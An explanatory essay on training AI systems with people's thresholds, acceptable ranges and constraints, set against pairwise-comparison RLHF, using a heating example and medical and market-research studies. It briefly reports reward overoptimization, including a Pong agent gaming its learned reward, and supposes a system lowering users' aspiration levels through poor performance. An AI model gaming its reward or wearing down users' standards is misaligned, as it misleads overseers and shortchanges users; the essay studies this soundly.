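# Asking people for acceptable ranges instead of pairwise preferences when training AI systems

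## What a comparison tells a learner and what it leaves out

Developers of AI systems commonly train them on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the developers use many thousands of these marks to build a model that can score answers nobody has judged. A comparison records which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable, since both may be excellent or both useless.

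People can also name the level at which an outcome becomes good enough, the lowest and highest values they would accept, or the limits a system must always respect. These answers suit what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Whether they make better training material than comparisons depends partly on how well people can give them and partly on what happens when a strong optimizer is applied to them.

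### From comparisons to a trained system

Training on comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, in three steps. First, about 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. Next, labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to give each output a numerical score. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels,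 the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes these three steps as the typical pipeline for large language models. It also covers newer variants. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons, and some training uses answers that a program can check, which requires no comparisons.

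A reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and the last step of the pipeline trains the language model to score higher on it. Overoptimization means raising a proxy score until the outcome gets worse by the standard the proxy stands for. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew as the language model drifted from its starting point. An exploitable objective is one that a strong optimizer can satisfy with outcomes its designers would reject. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) describe a small example from the video game Pong. When they fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

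### The missing zero point

The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two outcomes. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is a logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training consists of adjusting the scores until these predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

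Suppose the model gives outcome A a score of 2 and outcome B a score of 1. It then predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. It makes the same prediction if the scores are 102 and 101, or −49 and −50, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish between these scales, no matter how many are collected, and none of the scales includes a number at which outcomes become acceptable.

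Liu and colleagues note that shifting all rewards by the same amount leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged, so whoever fits the model has to fix the scale by some convention. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a constant so that the labelers' written answers scored 0 on average. Zero therefore marks the average quality of a labeler's answer, and an answer somewhat below it may still be usable. Because labelers compare answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant could also differ from one prompt to the next, and a score of 3 on a recipe need not mean the same as a score of 3 on a tax question.

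The lack of a fixed zero point for the scores doesn't matter in the reinforcement learning step. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution of that step, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β controls how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every term by e^(βc), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Adding a constant also doesn't change which answer scores highest, so a system that always gives that answer doesn't need a zero point.

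The gap matters once the system has other options, such as stopping its search, declining, or passing the request to a person. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) studies a method in which a system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, even if all N are poor. In the paper's experiments, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. Its remedy is to let labelers reject every answer on offer, which gives the reward scale a zero point separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

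### Anna, Ben and the heating

Suppose a home heating controller is learning which temperatures two people will accept. Anna accepts anything from 16 to 23 °C, and Ben accepts 20 to 22 °C. When asked whether 21 is better than 17, both say yes, so the controller stores identical records for them, even though 17 is acceptable to Anna and too cold for Ben.

More comparisons might distinguish Anna from Ben, but not if both have the same underlying scores. Suppose those scores are 0 at 21 °C, −1 at 20 and 22, −2 at 17, and −2.5 at 16 and 23. Anna tolerates scores down to −2.5 and Ben only down to −1, which fits both of their ranges. Both would then have the same odds on every comparison, such as about an 88% chance of picking 21 over 17, so no number of comparisons would show that Ben is much harder to please.

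The same matter can go to them in four forms.

| Question | Anna | Ben | What the controller learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison: "Which is better, 21 or 17 °C?" | 21 | 21 | 21 should score higher than 17 for both |
| Threshold: "What is the lowest temperature you accept?" | 16 | 20 | 17 suits Anna and is too cold for Ben |
| Range: "What are the lowest and highest temperatures you accept?" | 16 to 23 | 20 to 22 | Also where each finds the room too hot |
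| Constraint: "What limits must the heating respect?" | 16 to 23, and at most €80 a month | 20 to 22, and at most €120 a month | Also which temperatures become unacceptable because of their cost |

A threshold is a single level at which an outcome changes from unacceptable to acceptable, or the reverse. An acceptable range is an interval in which every value is acceptable to the person asked. A constraint is a limit that an outcome must respect, and it can apply to several measured quantities together. The last row shows why the extra quantities matter. In a cold month, when holding 20 °C costs €100, Anna rejects that temperature even though it is within her range. No setting that month satisfies both of them.

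Two ranges are easy to combine if cost doesn't matter. In *Humans-in-the-Building* (2024), the shared range runs from the highest of the lower limits to the lowest of the upper limits. For Anna and Ben, that is 20 to 22 °C, the whole of Ben's range. Pooled comparisons can hide which temperatures both people accept. Suppose Anna prefers 19 °C over 22 °C and Ben prefers the reverse. If only these two temperatures are compared, their answers cancel and the fitted scores are equal, as they would be if neither person cared. The ranges show that 22 °C is the better choice, because both people accept it and Ben does not accept 19 °C.

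Halpern and colleagues show that when comparisons are pooled this way, with unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks outcomes as the Borda count does. This voting rule scores each option by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. They observe that the rule tends to favor options with broad support over polarizing ones, which is somewhat reassuring for a household. But broad support here means winning many comparisons, and an option can do that while falling outside somebody's limits.

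The ranges also leave out information that comparisons can supply, such as whether Anna would enjoy 21 much more than 16, or where between 20 and 22 Ben is happiest.

Researchers studying real buildings have faced the same choice of question. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) considered asking office workers to compare temperatures. They dropped the idea after pilot studies because the room took about half an hour to settle at a new temperature, and by then a person had probably forgotten how the old one felt. They instead asked people whether they would prefer the room warmer, would prefer it cooler, or were satisfied. They assumed that each person has one best temperature, and treated "satisfied" as a sign that comfort has stopped rising or falling at that point. That interpretation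 doesn't fit somebody like Anna well, since she might be satisfied across seven degrees. *A data-driven approach to defining acceptable temperature ranges in buildings* instead derives acceptable ranges from occupants' answers in a global database of field studies.

Asking people for numbers raises problems of reliability and anchoring. Reliability is how far answers agree across people, or across occasions for one person. Ben may say 20 today and 19 next week. Comparisons have reliability problems too, and the labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another just under three-quarters of the time. Anchoring is the effect that a number or example shown beforehand has on the answer that follows. If Ben sees a thermostat reading 18 before he answers, he may give a lower minimum than he otherwise would.

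### Why comparisons became standard

The practical case for comparisons is strong. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to choose between them and needed no expertise. The researchers chose this format mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. It also worked where nobody could write down the goal. A backflip by a one-legged robot is hard to demonstrate and hard to define in code, but people can easily see which of two attempts comes closer. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

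In the simulated robot tasks, the learner did much better when trained on comparisons than on the true numerical scores, probably because the size of the scores varied so widely. In the Atari games, neither format was consistently better. These results concern scores on a scale that means little to the person using it. The experiments did not test whether people can consistently state a limit in familiar units, such as degrees or euros.

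Comparisons have a similar advantage for written text. Liu and colleagues point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as politeness or tone seldom have a single correct form. Statistical methods for analysing comparisons were also already available. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the different lines of reasoning that lead to the same formula, which helps explain why it appears in so many fields.

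Developers have sometimes collected judgments of acceptability but left them out of the reward model's training. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7 and mark whether each answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The researchers used these judgments for evaluation and trained the reward model only on comparisons. The dataset HelpSteer2-Preference included the label "Neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee, its makers discarded examples with that label before training.

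### The case against preferences as the target

Some critics object to aiming AI systems at preferences at all, however carefully the preferences are collected. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the prevailing view "preferentist" and break it into four theses, all of which they dispute: that human behavior approximately maximizes the satisfaction of preferences, that rationality consists in maximizing expected utility, that a system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system aligned with many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

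Two of their arguments bear directly on comparisons. The first is that a preference records that one option ranks above another but not why, so it gives little guidance on how the person would judge something new. The second is that some values can't be measured on one scale. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. Such a person may rank neither option above the other without regarding them as equally good. A single reward score cannot represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal. This difficulty appears in the work of Christiano and colleagues, who let raters mark two clips as impossible to compare and then left those pairs out of the data.

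Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the usual description of RLHF is misleading, because labelers mostly report how well an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and seldom what they would want for themselves. They therefore treat preferences as evidence about standards. In their view, an AI system should aim to meet the standards that fit its social role, and the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

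The paper concedes that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people readily trade one value against another, and a single score can be adequate. Heating a house looks like one of these settings, so the philosophical critique applies less strongly to Anna and Ben's controller than to a general-purpose assistant. The critique is also not an argument for acceptable ranges, although the paper mentions one way of combining values that keeps some within a certain range while maximizing others.

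Researchers still rely on preferences despite this critique. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes something closer to constraints, a floor of properties that a system must not violate, with broad room for different values above it. The paper acknowledges that such a floor would rule out a great many preferences that people actually hold.

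## Thresholds: the level at which an outcome becomes good enough

In Herbert Simon's 1955 account of satisficing, a person sets a threshold, called an aspiration level, and treats any option that reaches it as satisfactory. The search can end at the first such option. Simon expected the level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. In *Utility-Probability Duality*, Abbas and Matheson quote his remark that the level "may change from point to point in this sequence of trials".

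The economist Reinhard Selten extended the idea to people with several goals. His aspiration adaptation theory, which he proposed with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, covers cases where people have no formula for trading one goal against another. Rosenfeld and Kraus's *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* gives the example of a house buyer who cares about price, schools and distance from work. Under Selten's theory, the buyer sets an aspiration level for each goal and ranks the goals by urgency. The buyer works on the most urgent goal first and moves on once that goal reaches its aspiration level. If no house meets every level, the buyer lowers one of them, perhaps settling for a smaller house in the right place. Selten called this step retreat. He offered the theory as a starting point and thought that fitting it to real behavior would probably take many more experiments.

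### Acceptability, indifference and walking away

Ben's lowest acceptable temperature is 20 °C. He may not care whether the room is at 20 or 20.3 °C. If so, his indifference threshold, the smallest difference he cares about, is larger than 0.3 degrees. He might also put up with 17 °C all winter rather than move out. His reservation level, the temperature at which he would leave, would then be below 17 °C. All three are measured in degrees, so Ben could give any of them if asked vaguely what he "can live with".

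Medical researchers measure whether a patient's state is acceptable separately from whether it has improved. The "patient acceptable symptom state" is a level of symptoms at which patients consider themselves well, and the "minimum clinically important improvement" is the smallest change that matters to them. *Minimum clinically important improvement and patient acceptable symptom state* (2012) set out to estimate both for five rheumatic diseases in seven countries. Patients can improve without reaching an acceptable state, or be in an acceptable state without having improved. *Minimal important difference and patient acceptable symptom state for PFDI-20 and POPDI-6* followed patients for two years after surgery for pelvic organ prolapse. Of those who felt a little better, 61% said their state was acceptable and 39% did not. Of those who reported no change, 35% were in an acceptable state.

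A reservation level depends on what a person gets by leaving. In one of Rosenfeld and Kraus's negotiation exercises, players representing England and Zimbabwe bargained over a tobacco fund, and either side could quit. Zimbabwe would lose more if the talks failed, so England could reject offers that Zimbabwe would have to accept. Similarly, Ben's reservation level would rise if he found a warmer flat at the same rent, even though 20 °C would feel no different to him.

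Some AI systems store the aspiration and the floor separately. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, based on Selten's theory, that chooses among actions proposed by other software. When no action meets all its aspirations, the model lowers a designated one by a single step, but never below a fixed floor. If every action breaches some floor, it rejects them all. When the researchers moved a floor, the model's decisions changed correctly in 24 of 48 pairs of security cases, compared with a quarter of the pairs for a model that received the same levels as text in its prompt.

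### When the threshold is uncertain

A single threshold divides outcomes sharply, which seems too crude if 19.9 °C counts as a failure and 20 °C as a success. One answer is to treat the threshold itself as uncertain. Write T for the lowest temperature that Ben accepts. The utility of a temperature x is then the probability that x is high enough:

U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi interpreted utility along these lines in 1996, and Robert Bordley and LiCalzi developed the idea in a 2000 paper. According to Abbas and Matheson's summary of that paper, choosing the action most likely to meet an uncertain target is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

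Suppose T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 18 and 22 °C. This is an uncertainty interval for Ben's true minimum, not the range of temperatures he accepts. Inside the interval, U(x) = (x − 18)/4, so 19 °C has utility 0.25, 20 °C has 0.5 and 21 °C has 0.75. Utility is 0 below 18 °C and 1 above 22 °C. Even 30 °C has utility 1, because T is only a minimum and doesn't limit how hot the room can be.

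The shape of this function affects how a controller should treat variation. Heating that spends half its time at 16 °C and half at 22 °C has an average utility of 0.5, while a steady 19 °C, the same average temperature, has only 0.25. Varying the temperature is therefore better when a steady one will probably fall short. Near the top of the interval, a steady temperature is better. A steady 22 °C has utility 1, while switching evenly between 20 and 24 °C has an average of 0.75.

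Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, this scale has fixed end points. A utility of 0 means the outcome is certainly unacceptable, and 1 means it is certainly acceptable. The same formula describes a group. If the minimums of a building's occupants are spread evenly from 18 to 22 °C, half of them accept 20 °C. A controller that is unsure about Ben's minimum can ask him, but asking the occupants won't make them agree.

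The equivalence doesn't show that people think in thresholds. Any increasing utility function that runs from 0 to 1 has the mathematical form of a cumulative probability, even if the person has no threshold in mind. Abbas and Matheson prefer to read such a function purely as a statement of preferences, separate from beliefs about what will happen. On their reading, a utility of 0.5 at 20 °C doesn't mean that Ben has a 50% chance of finding the room acceptable.

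### Giving somebody else a target

A person who sets a threshold often asks someone else to meet it. Abbas and Matheson describe this as delegation from a principal, such as a company's owner, to an agent, such as a manager. If the agent's reward depends on reaching a fixed target, the agent will choose whatever is most likely to reach it, which may not be what the principal wants.

Suppose project A will earn between $3 million and $5 million and project B between $2 million and $10 million, with every amount in each range equally likely. An owner who cares about average earnings prefers B, which averages $6 million against A's $4 million. A manager whose target is $3 million picks A, because A is certain to reach it and B falls short one time in eight. A target can also be too high. Abbas and Matheson show that a target near the top of what a gamble can pay corresponds to risk-seeking behavior.

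Their remedy is to give each option its own target, which they call the aspiration equivalent. It is the level that the option has a probability of exceeding equal to its expected utility for the principal, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If F(x) is the probability that the option pays x or less, the aspiration equivalent x̂ satisfies

1 − F(x̂) = expected utility

If the owner's utility rises in a straight line from 0 at $0 to 1 at $10 million, project A has an expected utility of 0.4 and project B of 0.6. A has a 40% chance of beating its target of $4.2 million, and B has a 60% chance of beating its target of $5.2 million, so a manager who wants the best chance of beating the target picks B. With a more obvious target, the certain sum that the owner values as highly as the project, the manager would have no reason to prefer either project. Those sums are $4 million for A and $6 million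 for B, and each project has a 50% chance of beating its own.

The method also lets a principal revise a target when circumstances improve. In one example, a manager has an 85% chance of meeting a $3 million target, then discovers an alternative that is almost certain to meet it. Abbas and Matheson hold the principal's attitude to risk constant and calculate a new target of $4.1 million. The manager has a 95% chance of meeting it, so both the manager and the principal gain.

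The repair requires the principal to have a full utility function, and Abbas and Matheson also assume that the principal and agent agree on the probabilities. If the agent supplies the forecasts, an overly pessimistic forecast will produce an easier target. An analyst also has to calculate the aspiration equivalent, since no one could report it when asked. A developer who already knew a user's utility function would have little reason to ask for thresholds. For a developer who doesn't know it, the example is mainly a warning against using one stated threshold as the whole objective.

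### What patients call acceptable

Medical researchers have been asking patients for years whether an outcome is good enough. They usually ask a yes-or-no question about the patient's current state, record a symptom score at the same visit, and work out the threshold from the two, rather than asking patients to name it.

Wariaghli, Allali and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation and stability of the Patient Acceptable Symptom State (PASS) over time*, estimated a threshold for acceptable symptoms in 200 Moroccan patients with ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease that mainly affects the spine. They asked patients whether their current status was satisfactory, considering their daily activities, pain and functional impairment. After four weeks, 110 patients said yes. The researchers set the threshold at the 75th percentile of this group's scores. For overall pain on a scale from 0 to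 100, the threshold was 60, meaning that three-quarters of the satisfied patients scored 60 or lower and the other quarter were satisfied despite scoring above it.

The table shows how such thresholds changed between two visits or follow-up dates. The first three rows are from Wariaghli and colleagues. *Long-term outcomes of patients who rate symptoms of rheumatoid arthritis as 'satisfactory'* reports the rheumatoid arthritis figures. The hip replacement figures come from a Scottish hospital study, *Weighted predictive modelling estimation of patient acceptable symptom state*, and a registry study of 597 cases, *Patient-acceptable symptom state for the Oxford Hip Score and Forgotten Joint Score*. The last row is from *Thresholds for minimum clinically important difference, minimal important change*, which covers patients recovering from knee ligament surgery.

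| Patients and measure | Better scores are | Earlier threshold | Later threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankylosing spondylitis, overall pain (0–100) | Lower | 52 at 2 weeks | 60 at 4 weeks |
| Ankylosing spondylitis, night pain (0–100) | Lower | 50 at 2 weeks | 40 at 4 weeks |
| Ankylosing spondylitis, disease activity (0–10) | Lower | 4.2 at 2 weeks | 4.0 at 4 weeks |
| Rheumatoid arthritis, disease activity | Lower | 4.21 at 12 weeks | 3.90 at 52 weeks |
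| Hip replacement in Scotland, Oxford Hip Score (0–48) | Higher | 31.5 at 3 months | 36.2 at 12 months |
| Hip replacement registry, Oxford Hip Score (0–48) | Higher | 34 at 3 months | 40 at 1 year |
| Knee ligament surgery, confidence in the knee | Higher | 5.7 at 4 months | 8.8 at 12 months |

Wariaghli and colleagues describe their thresholds as stable except for pain, although two weeks is a short time to judge stability. In the longer studies, patients seem to become harder to satisfy as they recover. In *Thresholds of patient‐reported outcomes that define the patient acceptable symptom state*, Maksymowych, Gooch and colleagues (2010) also found that thresholds fell during a 24-week drug trial in ankylosing spondylitis. Thresholds were higher among women and among patients who were over 40, had been ill for more than ten years, were on a placebo, or were at English-speaking sites. The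 researchers concluded that the results, if confirmed, cast doubt on using the measure to assess absolute health.

Some of this movement could come from how the threshold is calculated. If a treatment removed nearly everyone's pain, three-quarters of the satisfied patients would have scores close to zero, and the estimated threshold would drop to about the same level even if no patient had become stricter. This could also help explain why the placebo group had higher thresholds. Other researchers choose the score that best separates satisfied from dissatisfied patients, but *Estimating meaningful thresholds for multi-item questionnaires using item response theory* explains that this cut-off changes with the proportion of patients who are satisfied. In the knee ligament study, that proportion rose from 36% at 4 months to 55% at 12 months.

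The choice of statistical method can change a threshold more than the passage of time does. *Mechanically aligned total knee arthroplasty demonstrates acceptable outcomes in obese patients* lists two published thresholds for the same questionnaire one year after knee replacement, 33.3 and 77.1, which come from different statistical methods.

The hip replacement results are more convincing. The registry researchers calculated thresholds in three ways, and all three were higher at one year than at three months. The Scottish team used a newer method because the usual ones are sensitive to how scores are distributed, and still found a rise of nearly five points. Patients' standards probably change during recovery, though by less than some of the published numbers suggest.

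### A threshold that follows what seems attainable

Recovering patients may expect more because more has become possible, which is how Simon thought aspiration levels behave. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns his idea into a formula for managers looking for ways to improve performance:

new aspiration = α × latest change in performance + (1 − α) × old aspiration

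The aspiration here is the improvement that a manager demands from a new option, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly that demand adapts. If α = 0.5 and the manager initially demands an improvement of 4 points, a 2-point fall in performance lowers the demand to 1. Another 2-point fall lowers it to −0.5, so the manager will now accept an option that makes things slightly worse. This is a serious problem for anyone who trains a system on such answers, because a system that performed badly for long enough could lower its users' thresholds until they accepted its results.

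Changing a threshold can also be sensible. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models people who try one strategy after another until they find one that meets their threshold, then keep it for the remaining time. The payoffs follow a normal distribution. People who accept the first strategy they try can expect an average payoff, and so can people who are never satisfied and keep switching, so the best threshold is somewhere in between. The paper proves that it is above the average payoff and rises with the time available. With a threshold one standard deviation above the average, each attempt has a 16% chance of success, and successful strategies have an average payoff about 1.5 standard deviations above the overall average. Somebody with less time should therefore set a lower threshold, even if their view of which outcomes are tolerable hasn't changed.

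In other searches, a changing threshold is a mistake. Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, studied 98 decision programs written by computer science students, 41 for a shopping task and 57 for a pricing task. In the shopping task, a program had to buy a television as cheaply as possible. Prices followed a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, each store visit cost 15, and the program could return to any earlier store at no extra charge. Another visit is worthwhile only if its expected saving is more than 15, which is the case only when the best price so far is above 789. A run of expensive stores doesn't change the cost of the next visit or the prices likely to be found there, so the best rule is to buy at 789 or less however long the search has lasted.

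None of the students used exactly this rule. Three judges classified about 30 of the 41 programs as combining two rules. These programs bought a television at once if its price was below some level, but if they hadn't found such a price after a set number of stores, they bought the cheapest one seen so far. Only about six programs relied on price alone. In their longer article, Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 53 other people to describe a strategy in ordinary language, and five judges classified about 28 of those strategies as combining the same two rules. Combining the rules therefore doesn't seem to be a habit that comes from programming.

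The shopping programs spent about 5% more on average than the best rule would have. Students told to get the best possible result showed no statistically significant advantage over students told to copy their own habits. Rosenfeld and Kraus didn't test whether the programs that relaxed their threshold did worse than the others, so the extra spending may have had other causes.

The pattern was different in the pricing task, where programs set the price and quality of a monopolist's product over 50 periods. Their average profit was about a third below the maximum. Most dealt with price before quality, as Selten's theory predicts, but only about 5 of the 57 revised a level they had already set. In questionnaires, many students said they had already found the best price and saw no reason to revisit it. People seem to lower a threshold when they believe it is out of reach, and to leave it unchanged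 otherwise.

These results complicate the question a developer would ask a user. A shopper who starts out hoping to pay 750 for a television might give that as a threshold and still buy at 850 after visiting ten stores. A system that treated 750 as the most the shopper would pay would reject televisions the shopper would have bought. A better question would specify how long the shopper has been searching and what else is available.

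### A threshold that depends on something else

Ben says he accepts nothing below 20 °C, but he might accept 19 if it took €40 off the monthly bill. His minimum therefore depends on the bill, and if he is asked for a minimum without being told the bill, he has to assume one. If Anna assumes a low bill and Ben a high one, their answers are not comparable.

Patients have had the same difficulty. *Anchor questions to improve patient-reported outcome measure interpretability* asked people undergoing knee or hip replacement about the standard question. They found it relevant but complex, and wanted it to name the joint, since someone with a good knee and a bad back might otherwise answer about their general health. Some also felt that a yes or no couldn't express how pain and disability combine in daily life. Rosenfeld and Kraus's judges had a similar problem with programs that set quality as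 a function of price, because those programs had no separate quality threshold for a judge to identify.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the threshold at several fixed values of the other attribute. Ben could give his lowest acceptable temperature for a bill of €80, then for €100 and €120. His answers would show whether his minimum changes with the bill, though the number of questions grows quickly as more attributes are added.

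## Ranges: asking for the lowest and highest acceptable value

If Ben writes "20 to 22 °C" on a form, the meaning of his answer depends on the question. If the form asked which temperatures he accepts, his answer is an acceptable range, so 20, 21 and 22 will all do. If it asked how warm the living room is, his answer is an uncertainty interval, because the room has only one temperature and Ben thinks it is somewhere between 20 and 22.

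Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, use dice to illustrate the difference between conjunctive and disjunctive sets. The numbers on a die's faces, 1 to 6, are a conjunctive set because the die has all six. The possible totals of two dice, 2 to 12, are a disjunctive set because each roll produces only one of them.

A controller should use an acceptable range differently from an uncertainty interval. It can choose the cheapest temperature in Ben's acceptable range. But suppose he has forgotten the correct water pressure for the boiler and thinks it is between 1 and 2 bar. Choosing 1 bar because it is the easiest to maintain would probably be a mistake, so the controller should look up the correct figure. A wide acceptable range means that Ben is easy to please, while a wide uncertainty interval means that he knows little, and better information should narrow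 it.

### Why overconfidence may not carry over

People are usually overconfident when they give uncertainty intervals. When asked for an interval they are 90% sure contains a fact, such as the year of Mozart's birth, they give one that contains it as little as half the time, according to *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023). *The effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes a 2004 experiment in which Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people were less overconfident when they gave a lower and an upper limit separately, each with 90% confidence, than when they gave a single 80% interval. Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about each limit separately brings more evidence to mind.

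Asking people to rule values out can help more. In *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)* (Welsh and Begg, 2018), 31 students estimated how many circles were on a screen. When they gave a minimum and a maximum, fewer than 30% of their ranges contained the true number, although they were about 75% confident on average. With the alternative method, students saw two numbers, chose the one they thought was closer to the truth, and said how sure they were. A student who was certain that 100 was closer than 200 had ruled out everything above 150, so the computer removed those values. After ten rounds, the remaining range contained the true number about 85% of the time.

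Much of that improvement came from wider ranges. The remaining ranges were 264 circles wide on average, compared with 72 to 84 for the ranges that students stated directly. The true number was always between 100 and 300, so a fixed interval only 200 circles wide would have contained it every time, though the students had no way of knowing this. The method also produced better best guesses, which had a correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, while the guesses from direct questions had almost no correlation.

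Researchers disagree about whether people's intervals are too narrow because people think they know more than they do or because they misunderstand the request. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people gave 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, but expected a much smaller share of them, such as 50%, to be right. Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author discuss a similar result, in which people expected about 60% of their 90% intervals to contain the truth, and conclude that people misunderstand the request and give intervals in which they are closer to 60% confident.

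Soll and colleagues separated a person's ignorance from real variation in the world. They asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to commute, and had people assign probabilities to several ranges of times. The spread roughly matched the real spread of commuting times in census figures. But someone who is also unsure what a typical commute is should spread the probabilities more widely than that, and participants didn't do this enough. They knew there were gaps in their knowledge but didn't know how to allow for them.

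Overconfidence is a gap between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Ben can't be overconfident in this sense when he gives an acceptable range, because the range has no single true value to contain and he doesn't attach a probability to it. This is the main reason to expect acceptable ranges to be different. Ben also doesn't have to judge how wide to make the range to account for what he doesn't know, which Soll and colleagues found people do badly.

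The argument assumes that Ben knows his own limits. If he has never spent an evening at 19 °C, his minimum of 20 is partly a guess about how 19 would feel. Each end of his range then has its own uncertainty interval, and he may well underestimate its width.

Other causes of narrow intervals could also affect acceptable ranges. Welsh and Begg suggest that people who start from a best guess and work outward stop at the first plausible limit. Ben might start at 21 °C, his favorite temperature, and stop at 20 without considering whether 19 would do. They also cite evidence that people prefer a narrow, informative interval to a wide one that is more likely to be right, and Ben might narrow his range for the same reason. Starting with a wide range and asking him which temperatures he would reject could reveal more of what he tolerates, though the starting range might influence his answer.

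### Drawing a range

Ellerby and colleagues tested both kinds of interval in one survey. Forty participants, many of them students or staff at the University of Nottingham, answered 63 questions on a touchscreen by drawing an ellipse along a scale. The ends of the ellipse marked the ends of the interval, so one stroke recorded the interval's position and width.

In the first part, participants saw a chart of pets' life expectancies, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat, and reproduced the ranges for eight animals. The ranges they drew correlated with those on the chart, on average at 0.97 for the midpoints and 0.89 for the widths.

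The second part mixed real variation with missing information. Participants saw six sets of blue and yellow marbles, each with five rows of seven, and estimated how many blue marbles the rows contained. The screen hid six marbles in every row at first, then three, then none. When all the marbles were visible and the rows contained different numbers of blue ones, the right answer was a range covering all the rows, and participants gave it accurately. Each additional marble of difference between the rows widened their ranges by 0.99 marbles. Each hidden marble widened them by only 0.78, even though it could have been either color.

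Ellerby and colleagues interpret the difference as overconfidence about the hidden marbles and good calibration about the visible ones. The evidence for overconfidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared people's intervals with the full range of possible values, including unlikely ones. With six marbles hidden in each row, the number of hidden blue ones could be anything from 0 to 6, and a slope of 0.78 implies an interval about 4.7 marbles wide. If each hidden marble is equally likely to be blue or yellow, independently of the others, an interval from 1 to 5 would contain the true number in 97% of rows. Somebody who drew an interval slightly narrower than the maximum could therefore have been judging the odds sensibly.

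Participants answered accurately about visible ranges, which is encouraging, but reproducing a range is easier than reporting one's own standard. They could read the lifespans from the chart and count the visible marbles. Anna can't look up the coldest room she would accept, and none of the 63 questions asked for a limit of this kind. The study shows that people can use an ellipse to express a range they already know, but it didn't test how well people know their own limits.

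The ellipse also doesn't show which kind of interval the person had in mind. In the last part of the survey, participants rated how well various words described them. They drew wider intervals for rare words such as "taciturn" than for common ones such as "quiet", and most circled the whole scale for words the researchers had invented. If Anna circled an entire temperature scale, she could mean that every temperature suits her or that she doesn't understand the question. The question has to make clear what the interval stands for, and a separate "don't know" option would help.

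### Price ranges

Market researchers often ask for acceptable ranges in money. The best-known method comes from the Dutch economist Peter van Westendorp, who proposed four questions in 1976. They ask at what price a product would be:

- so cheap that the buyer would doubt its quality
- a bargain
- starting to seem expensive, but still worth considering
- too expensive to consider

Suppose Anna answers €20, €50, €90 and €140 for a new thermostat. Her outer answers give an acceptable range of €20 to €140, and her inner answers show where she begins to have reservations. The lower limit is useful because asking only for the most she would pay would not reveal it.

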